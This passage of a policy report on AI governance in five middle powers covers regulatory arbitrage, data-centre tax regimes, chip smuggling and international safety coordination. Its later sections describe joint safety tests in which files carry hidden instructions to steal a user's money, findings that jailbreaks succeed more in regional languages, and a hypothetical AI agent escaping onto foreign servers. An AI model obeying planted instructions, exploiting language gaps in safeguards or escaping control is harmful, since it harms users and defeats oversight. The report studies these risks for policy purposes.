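| Model trained abroad, duty covers only training in Brazil | 30 | 5 | 0 | +25 |
| Model trained abroad, duty covers all models sold in Brazil | 0 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

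Governments can therefore prevent much arbitrage by basing rules on where a company sells its AI instead of where it develops it. The EU tried this for copyright in a recital to the AI Act, which explains the law but does not bind by itself. Under the recital, providers selling general-purpose models in Europe should respect EU copyright rules wherever they trained the models. But a firm selling in twenty countries then faces twenty sets of rules. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes this as a trade-off between the risks of arbitrage and those of fragmentation.

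Some firms will stay and break the rules. In Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold's model of regulation, companies choose whether to comply or evade, regulators decide whether to pursue the evaders, and companies can still leave the market at the end. A firm that expects no enforcement at home has little reason to pay for a move. Indonesia's data protection law took full effect without an authority to enforce it, so evading it would have been cheaper than relocating.

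### Why data centres go to Johor

The Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore, has attracted many of the region's new data centres. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 because its data centres were using a lot of water and 7% of the city's electricity, according to Fortune (2025). The pause lasted until 2022 and redirected projects to Johor, as White & Case's *What is propelling Malaysia’s data centre boom?* explains. Johor's operating capacity grew by an average of 145% a year from 2019 to 2024, though from a very small base. By May 2026 it had about 897 megawatts installed, according to the credit rating agency Moody's, cited in Bernama's *Johor Emerges As Cost-efficient Data Centre Alternative To Singapore*.

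Building data centres in Johor instead of Singapore is regulatory arbitrage of an energy rule. AI rules can't explain the choice, since Malaysia and Singapore both relied on voluntary AI guidance. Land, power, investment incentives and Singapore's international cables explain most of it. Electricity prices for large data centres in Malaysia rose by 10–15% in 2025, but a credit-rating director quoted by EdgeProp still considered Johor cheaper than Singapore.

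The Indonesian island of Batam is also close to Singapore, and its data centre developers can offer similar access to Singaporean customers. But light AI rules do not seem to be a strong attraction. Indonesia's draft AI rules are unsigned, yet Widianto reports that its progress has been slow compared with Malaysia and Singapore, which have secured billions of dollars from global technology firms. Analysts blame a shortage of skilled workers and of infrastructure, including chips.

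### India's tax holiday and Brazil's Redata

India is competing for foreign cloud companies on tax. Its 2026–27 budget proposed a tax holiday until 31 March 2047 for those that use data centres in India, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty*. The data centre must belong to an Indian operator that the government has approved for the scheme. An American cloud company could serve a bank in Dubai from servers in Mumbai without owing Indian tax on the income. Sales to Indian customers would remain taxable and would have to go through an Indian reseller, according to Vikaspedia's *Budget 2026–27 sets the stage for India as a global hub*.

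The relief removes a cost created by Indian tax law, which generally taxes foreign companies on income from activities in India. It does not affect the AI rules of the countries where the customers live.

President Lula signed Redata, Brazil's special tax regime for data centres, into law on 15 September 2026, according to *Nova lei cria incentivo fiscal para instalação de datacenters no Brasil*, an official notice from the lower house, the Câmara dos Deputados. Redata suspends several federal taxes on servers and components, and the suspension can become a permanent exemption once a company meets the conditions. The law expressly covers the training and running of AI models. An earlier version, a temporary presidential measure, had lapsed because Congress never voted on it.

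A company that takes the relief must:

- offer at least 10% of the new capacity to the Brazilian market, or spend an extra 10% of the value of the untaxed equipment on research and development;
- invest 2% of that value in research and development in Brazil, with at least 40% of the money going to the digital economy in the North, Northeast and Centre-West;
- obtain all its electricity from renewable or low-emission sources;
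- use no more than 0.05 litres of water per kilowatt-hour.

A data centre with R$1 billion of untaxed equipment would owe R$20 million in research spending, and another R$100 million if it reserved no capacity for Brazil. The research and capacity requirements fall by a fifth for sites in the three poorer regions. The water limit is strict compared with the industry's average use, which is commonly estimated at about 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour.

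Congress weakened the energy condition. The Chamber's text required "clean or renewable" sources, but the Senate changed this to "renewable or low-emission" and dropped its own definition of low emission. According to BMA's *Redata* (2026), a law firm briefing, the energy minister argued the next day that natural gas should qualify. The ministry has not yet decided. Brazilian planners already expected data centres to need 5.6 gigawatts by 2030, and they think the incentives will bring that demand forward.

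The benefits may be short-lived. Machado Meyer, another law firm, pointed out that most of the relief under the bill would end on 31 December 2026 because of a wider tax reform, leaving mainly the import tax exemption. Companies that buy their servers in 2027 would therefore gain much less. The government's February estimate of the cost also falls, from R$5.2 billion in 2026 to about R$1 billion in each of the next two years, according to Lokmat Times' *Brazilian Chamber approves special tax regime for Data Centres*.

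None of the conditions concerns what the AI in the data centre can do. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy, wrote the Chamber's version of Redata and is also the rapporteur of the stalled AI bill. Congress could agree on tax relief for AI training well before rules for the models, partly because business groups and parliamentary caucuses were pressing hard for the relief. Their manifesto, Frentes Parlamentares' *Uma decisão estratégica que o Brasil não pode mais adiar* (2026), cites United Nations figures showing that data centres account for a fifth of the value of new greenfield investment projects.

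### Renting chips offshore

Chinese companies provide the best evidence that large-scale arbitrage happens in AI, although the rules they avoid are American export controls. The controls kept the most advanced Nvidia chips out of China, but a Chinese developer could rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand, train its model there and bring the trained model back to China. This is the profitable case in the table above, because the controls depended on where the chips were and the developer could move the work without losing its customers.

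Reuters reviewed internal records from the Singapore company Megaspeed that show about $13.3 billion in AI computing deals in 2024 and 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). A Singapore unit of the Chinese company Alibaba appears often in the records, with billions of dollars in refundable deposits and agreements for computing capacity until 2028. The total includes contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, so some of the money may be counted twice.

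In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export control office, reminded exporters that they need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere for a company with a Chinese parent. It was less clear whom the chips were for when a Malaysian operator owned them and a Chinese customer only used them remotely. BIS now takes a strict view of some past arrangements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls that view contestable.

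A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 addresses the gap by basing controls, in effect, on who uses a chip rather than where it is. Exporters need a licence for chips that they know will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese parents. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, roughly equal to 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022. BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres so that operators cannot stay below the threshold by splitting their sites. Data centres that already exceed it have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

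The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. This favours American cloud companies over local ones. For example, an Indonesian operator on Batam needs a licence, but Microsoft does not. India is not on the list, which may help it compete for data centres as much as its tax holiday does.

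### Smuggling through Southeast Asia

Other buyers moved the chips themselves. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with helping to divert servers to China. In the alleged scheme, described in eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, a front company in Southeast Asia ordered servers that travelled through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, where a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The front company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, but prosecutors still have to prove how many of the servers reached China.

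Inspections were weak. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer, but prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw non-working dummies, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Before a U.S. government inspection that December, a recording captured the broker Willy Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November. Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is still at large.

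EconoTimes reports five American prosecutions with 14 defendants. In Taiwan, prosecutors have indicted nine people and allege that 74 of 130 advanced servers entered China.

Governments in Southeast Asia are also investigating. Singapore charged four firms in July over servers sent to Malaysia and seized S$56 million in assets (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). On 13 November it charged a fifth individual, who faces 41 charges over 917 servers (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). The charges are for fraud, for allegedly deceiving suppliers, because the export controls are American law. Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported hardware. Indonesian police, acting on an FBI request, raided another Megaspeed subsidiary and found empty racks and no chips (Soeriaatmadja, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026).

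These countries had busy ports, many legitimate data centres and, until November, no American licence requirement for most chip buyers. None of their governments set out to be a haven for those buyers, but a country can become useful for arbitrage simply because a foreign rule does not apply there.

### No known flight from an AI law

No public report describes a developer moving its training or product releases to Vietnam, Brazil, India, Indonesia or Singapore to avoid an AI law. This is not strong evidence that it never happens, because a company would be unlikely to announce that motive and could say it moved for cheaper electricity. Brazil's software industry has predicted that a copyright duty would send training abroad, which is plausible under one version of the duty but untested.

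Few companies have probably used these states to escape stricter rules so far. The EU's high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027, Brazil's bill is not law, and Europe's duties on general-purpose models apply wherever the developer trains them. Inference Magazine's opinion essay *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* adds that headquarters, managers, shareholders and major markets tie companies to particular places. Lancieri and colleagues suggest that the United States could be the haven, because its deregulation in January 2025 may have invited companies to move operations there.

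The risk would grow if governments began to regulate what happens inside a laboratory. The SAFE AI Act, the American discussion draft, would allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. If such limits applied only to training in the United States, an American developer could build a training centre in Johor or on Batam. The November chip rule would not stop this, because it exempts buyers with American headquarters. Congress could prevent it by applying the limits to American companies wherever they train, but would have much less control over a foreign developer that already had its chips.

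### Lessons from tax, pollution and privacy

Tax provides the strongest evidence that lax rules attract companies. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman) estimates that multinationals shift about 36% of the profits they earn abroad to tax havens. Much of this happens on paper, as when a company assigns a patent to a subsidiary in a low-tax country while its engineers stay at home. A finished AI model is almost as easy to move as a patent, but training is harder to move because it requires a data center with chips and electricity.

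Pollution is closer to training in that respect. Rema Hanna found in a 2010 paper that American multinationals affected by the tightening of the US Clean Air Act increased their foreign assets by about 5% and their foreign output by about 9%. The firms did not favour developing countries, where environmental rules were presumably weaker. If AI developers behave similarly, strict rules would move a small share of their work, mostly to places that already have the infrastructure.

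Companies can partly choose their regulator under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, because the regulator in the country of a company's European headquarters takes the lead on its cross-border cases. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and Lancieri and colleagues say that these companies captured the Irish regulator and held back enforcement. Taxes and the English language also drew companies to Dublin, in several cases years before the GDPR, so lax enforcement cannot be the only reason they are there.

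The arrangement works only because other European regulators must accept the lead regulator's role. ASEAN has no similar arrangement, so a company in Singapore cannot rely on a friendly regulator there to meet Vietnam's rules. Common testing standards could change this. If Brazil and Vietnam agreed to accept tests done elsewhere, companies would look for the most lenient approved laboratory. The governments would need a way to check the laboratories, or at least the right to reject a result.

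### When companies hold products back

Strict rules can also keep products out of a country. Apple and Meta, for example, held some of their newest AI models back from Europe because they were unsure how the law would apply, according to Lancieri and colleagues. But when Apple postponed its AI features there in 2024, it blamed the EU's competition rules for large platforms rather than the AI Act. European iPhones received most of the features about five months after American ones. A larger effect followed the GDPR. Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of these apps were probably of little value or abused people's data, so users lost less than these figures suggest.

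After the data protection authority's order of July 2024, Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil and launched its AI assistant there only in October. Brazilians went without some features for about three months, but they can now object to Meta training AI on their data.

By the same arithmetic, smaller countries probably face more of this risk. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same whether a product has six million potential users or 280 million. If a special audit cost $5 million, a developer earning $3 million a year in Singapore would leave, while one earning $50 million in Indonesia would pay for it and stay.

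## What these states add to coordination on frontier risk

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, so the five governments would have to act on foreign developers, some of which don't need them as customers. At present none of the five can make a foreign laboratory test a model before release, but each can block a service that is already causing problems.

### What each government could demand today

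| | Test the model before release | Report an incident | Halt a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | No; only products built on the model need classification | Serious incidents, if the AI law reaches foreign suppliers | Suspension under the AI law; network blocking, used on Telegram in 2025 |
| Brazil | No | Breaches of personal data | Orders from the data authority; blocking by a court, used on X in 2024 |
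| India | No | Cyber incidents, within six hours | Blocking under the IT Act, used on TikTok in 2020 |
| Indonesia | No | Breaches of personal data | Blocking by the ministry, used on Grok in 2026 |
| Singapore | No | Serious breaches of personal data | Removal and blocking orders in certain cases |

Blocking a service can get a company to comply if it wants access to the market. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X for more than five weeks, until the company paid its fines and appointed a legal representative in the country. But a block takes effect only after a product is released, and only inside one country.

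The American government can reach further, even without a statute. In 2026 the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for users worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. If a company agrees to such a request, users in India and Indonesia lose the model too, and their governments have no say.

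### The network of institutes and its joint tests

Singapore is the only one of the five that regularly tests models with other governments. It belongs to a group that ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Kenya, launched in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the members met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed a new mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits "safety", and the group's official work is now on how to measure AI systems.

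The network has run three joint exercises. In the November 2024 pilot, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on two platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, and compared how differences in method changed the results. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* presents the lessons as more about procedure than about the model.

In early 2025, Singapore led the second exercise, which tested whether a model's safeguards hold up outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The participating institutes had 699 English prompts translated into nine languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules).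 Singapore then ran the prompts on two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged each answer, and native speakers checked its judgments.

Safeguards were slightly weaker in most other languages than in English, generally by no more than 10 to 15%. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest in every language, and protection of intellectual property was strongest. In Malay, Telugu and several other languages, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. The machine judge missed subtle cases, so Vij and colleagues think people must still check its judgments. They mostly ran each test once, with few annotators and some clumsy translations, so small differences between languages are unreliable.

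The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 79 tasks for each of Singapore's two topics. In some of them, a user makes an innocent request, such as reading a file, and the file contains a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent passes if it does the job and ignores the hidden instruction. It fails if it carries out any part of the theft or refuses the innocent request. All the tools were simulated, so no money could move, but this made the test less realistic.

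Seah and colleagues were trying to improve methods and warn that results were not the main point, which is fair for a young science. But the network has yet to establish jointly, before a new frontier model is released, whether it is dangerous, as many people would expect the network to do. The second exercise used models well behind the frontier and did not cover biological weapons or loss of control. The cybersecurity work in the third exercise comes closest to frontier risk.

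Participation is also limited. China has never belonged to the network. The United States helped lead the pilot but was absent from the second exercise, and UK AISI does not list it among the participants in the third. India has its own safety institute but took part in neither the second nor the third exercise, even though the agents had to work in Hindi.

### A research agenda that both sides signed up to

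Singapore has had more success bringing American and Chinese researchers together. In April 2025 it hosted more than 100 scientists from 11 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which they published in May, divides the field into three parts: assessing the risks of a system, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after deployment through monitoring and intervention.

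Its most useful idea for diplomacy is that rivals have a selfish reason to share some research. Aircraft makers compete on price and performance but exchange safety findings, because a crash scares passengers away from all of them. Rivals in AI might likewise gain from sharing methods for detecting that a model is deceiving its testers, or for checking that another laboratory has kept a promise. The same reasoning does not apply to research on making models more capable, even when it has some safety benefit, and the participants had to decide for themselves where to draw the line.

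The document does not commit anyone to spend money or change how they release models. The participants came as experts and could not bind their employers or governments. Still, few capitals could have held this meeting. Singapore does business with both powers and has no frontier developer of its own to protect. The agenda also gives later negotiators a shared list of what they do not yet know how to do.

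### The Delhi declaration

More governments have signed joint statements on AI over time, but the statements have become weaker on frontier risk. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration in Britain, recognising that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Brazil, India, Indonesia and Singapore signed, as did the United States and China.

India hosted the fourth summit in the series in February 2026 and named it the AI Impact Summit. By the time India published the final declaration, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, including the United States and China. This was a diplomatic achievement, since the United States and Britain had refused to sign the previous summit's statement in Paris. The declaration is voluntary and covers themes such as wider access to computing power, economic growth, AI for science and worker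 training. Its passage on secure and trusted AI favours technical solutions and voluntary, industry-led measures. The passage does not require testing of frontier models, limit them or include a plan for emergencies.

Several developers made separate voluntary promises at the summit to publish aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages and local settings. These promises are valuable for India, which has hundreds of millions of people who don't use AI in English, but keeping them would reveal little about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

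### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and are to publish an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. One member is Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the committee that drafted India's AI guidelines.

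The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Kao, ASEAN's secretary-general, said in Shanghai that it had closed with a clear message that its success would also depend on what governments did before meeting again in 2027. He also claimed a consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans", but no rule in the five countries comes close to enforcing that.

For small states, the UN's one clear advantage over the institute network is that they are all members. Vietnam and Indonesia are entitled to seats in the Dialogue but did not take part in the network's joint tests. However, the Dialogue's agreements do not bind the country with the most advanced AI laboratories, which voted against the panel's membership.

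### What Trump and Xi decided

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for frontier risk, have begun to talk to each other directly. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

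Xi then visited Washington in late September. The two sides agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same two agreements and describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. In Brazil, Senado Notícias summed up the meeting by reporting that the presidents had ruled out regulation, which is right about rules for companies but leaves out the channel.

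Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that there was no formal AI agreement. They are right that the two governments need to talk regularly before a crisis, because a hotline is more useful between officials who speak every month than between officials who have never spoken.

Bessent said the new dialogue would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at the talks Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed a human must be involved in any major military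 action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The next meeting is in Shenzhen in November, and the presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The incident channel covers only the United States and China. If an American AI agent escaped and copied itself to servers in Johor or Mumbai, Washington would have an agreed way to tell Beijing but not Kuala Lumpur or Delhi. The planned ASEAN AI Safety Network could relay such warnings within Southeast Asia if it opens and someone passes them on to it.

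### What a coalition of middle powers could do

Some researchers and politicians think the states in between should form a coalition without waiting. Their proposals differ mainly in what the coalition would use to influence developers.

Under pooled testing, several governments would fund one testing body and all accept its results. They would need no leverage over developers if developers cooperated, and some have reason to. Companies already voluntarily give the British and American institutes access to certain models before release, partly because the institutes' staff find problems the companies missed. A Southeast Asian or Indian body could do the same for languages and settings that developers know poorly.

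The cost is moderate for a group but heavy for one poor country. Britain's institute has about £66 million a year. Split ten ways, that is £6.6 million each, still several times the roughly $2 million India set aside for the whole "Safe and Trusted AI" strand of its national mission. Expertise is harder to share than money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) labels the network's multilingual exercise "extractive collaboration" because Kenya annotated Kiswahili answers but did not choose the models or define the measures, and had no recorded right to repeat the test. Singapore led that exercise. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks in the next one, so the division of labour can change, but a pool in which Singapore designs the tests and everyone else labels the answers would give the others little independent judgement.

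Members would agree on shared conditions for market access, so that nobody could sell a frontier model to their residents unless it had passed certain tests. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a stronger version in 2023. An international body would certify countries rather than companies, and members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries.

The hypothetical $5 million audit would drive a developer out of Singapore but not out of Indonesia. If both countries required the audit and accepted the same result, the developer would weigh $5 million against combined earnings of $53 million and stay in both. Singapore would provide the testers that Indonesia is short of, and Indonesia would provide the customers that Singapore is short of.

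Of these states, India has the most to contribute. OpenAI said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in India, more than in any other country except the United States. But many of them pay little or nothing, so losing the Indian market would hurt a company's growth more than its current income.

A developer would probably comply if the test resembled what it already does for Europe. If not, it might delay its newest model in those countries, as companies have done in Europe and Brazil, or offer an older one. It could also complain to the US government. The United States already has a tariff on Brazil that rests partly on digital policy, and Indonesia's unratified trade agreement forbids making access to a technology a condition of doing business. A coalition makes each member less exposed because American officials would have to punish several trading partners at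 once, but in 2026 they threatened fourteen economies in one announcement.

The five states have less leverage over chips, minerals and data centres than it may seem. The choke points in chip production are in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Singapore makes many ordinary chips, and Vietnam assembles and tests chips, but a developer could find other suppliers for most of that work.

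China has shown that minerals can give a state leverage. It restricted rare earth exports in 2025, and American negotiators were still asking for normal shipments in September 2026. Its strength is in refining as well as mining. Brazil has very large rare earth deposits but produces little. Indonesia mines more than half of the world's nickel and has banned exports of the raw ore since 2020, which brought in smelters, many of them Chinese. Nickel goes mostly into steel and batteries, so a ban on nickel exports would hurt carmakers long before AI laboratories. In July 2025 Indonesia promised the United States that it would lift restrictions on critical mineral exports, which would weaken its leverage if the trade agreement took effect.

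Data centres are a better tool for a narrower purpose. A government can require operators, as a condition of their permits, to know who rents their chips and to report very large training runs. Operators cannot easily move a finished building to avoid these duties. The duties would not cover models trained abroad, for example in Texas, and they would make the host country less attractive to developers choosing new sites. If Malaysia, Indonesia, India and Brazil adopted the same duties together, developers would have less reason to play them off against each other.

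Alex Amadori and colleagues proposed in 2025 that middle powers start a treaty without the great powers, promising not to build superintelligence and putting increasing economic pressure on any state that tries. They hope membership will grow until the great powers are better off joining than staying out.

The closest precedent, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, is discouraging. It has been in force since 2021 and has more than 70 parties, including Vietnam and Indonesia, and Brazil has signed it, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Treaties work better when they limit what outsiders can sell. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. But the United States helped lead that effort from the start, and the outsiders were mostly small buyers. Under an AI treaty, small buyers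 would have to put pressure on the two main sellers.

Some evidence suggests that the great powers care about the allegiance of these states. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators, who have an interest in saying so, say Washington sought AI talks because it feared losing ground after China formed partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. A coalition that both sides wanted to win over could ask for seats in the incident channel or access to test results, which are much easier to grant than a halt to a model's release.

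### The case for putting access first

Many governments would decline to join such a coalition even though they understand the danger. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met there, Indonesia's president, Prabowo Subianto, told the other leaders that developing countries "must not merely become consumers of technology". He said that "openness without fairness is not partnership, but dependency" and asked for access to AI, skills and research and for a part in shaping AI's development, according to *Prabowo urges developing countries to play role in AI development* (Antara News, 2026).

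A minister in Jakarta knows the country is short of doctors this year but can only guess whether an engineered pandemic will come later. Money and trained staff used to test foreign models cannot go to other needs. Ministers may also think that if frontier models are dangerous, the countries that build and profit from them should pay to make them safe.

The second objection is that safety rules protect whoever is already ahead. An audit costs a new laboratory in Bengaluru far more per user than it costs a company with a billion users. India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 on similar grounds, because the treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and asked everyone else to do without. The Indian government would see a global cap on training runs in much the same way if it were set after American and Chinese companies had done their own.

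The strength of this objection depends on the rule. Indian and Vietnamese startups build on downloaded models, so restrictions on publishing model weights would affect them. Singapore's own language model is also based on one from Alibaba. A testing duty that begins at a very high computing threshold would not affect the startups, since none trains models of that size. A coalition that wanted India and Indonesia as members would therefore do better to start with testing and leave open models for later, though open models pose some of the risk.

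The danger also no longer looks remote. India's central bank has already ordered banks to check their defences against frontier models that can hack. Chua and colleagues list poor cybersecurity among the problems that Southeast Asian countries share, and advise them to cooperate on catastrophic risk as well as on building skills. A country with weak hospitals and old software may have more to lose from a biological or cyber attack than the country whose laboratory built the model.

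### Where one gap is enough

How much these states can contribute depends on the risk. For some risks, the most careless participant determines how well everyone is protected, which economists call a weakest-link problem. For others, each participant adds some protection whatever the rest do.

Leaked weights are the clearest weakest-link case. If thirty countries have data centres that hold copies of a dangerous model, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of letting a copy escape, the chance of at least one leak in a given year is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. If five of those countries halve their own risk, the total falls only to about 43%. Thieves also look for the worst-defended site, so the real picture is worse than this calculation implies. Once one copy is public, security at the other twenty-nine sites no longer protects that model. The protocol Bessent described in May would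 have this problem, because the United States and China could both guard their models well and still lose one from a rented server elsewhere.

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that people trying to break models' safeguards in Singapore's public red-teaming challenge succeeded more often in regional languages than in English. If a model refuses a dangerous question in English but answers it in Malay, anyone with a translation program can get the answer. This is the best argument for Singapore's testing work, because a fix in Malay or Telugu improves the model for everyone, and American laboratories are badly placed to find such faults on their own.

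A biological attack may also need only one gap, such as a single DNA supplier that doesn't check its orders, so careful screening in Singapore would send an attacker to a careless supplier elsewhere. But once an outbreak begins, every hospital that can recognise an unusual infection shortens it, and a laboratory in Jakarta helps even if its neighbours have none.

Loss of control may start in one laboratory, most likely in a country outside this group, but an AI agent that escapes needs computers to run on. A government that knows who rents the data centres in its country, and can order one to shut down within hours, would limit the damage. The more governments can do this, the fewer places the agent can run.

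Conditions on market access can influence AI developers without every country taking part. If the countries that adopt a rule account for a tenth of a developer's income, they have some influence over that developer immediately, and they gain more as other countries join. The rule gives them no influence over people who run a downloaded model at home or over a laboratory that sells nothing.
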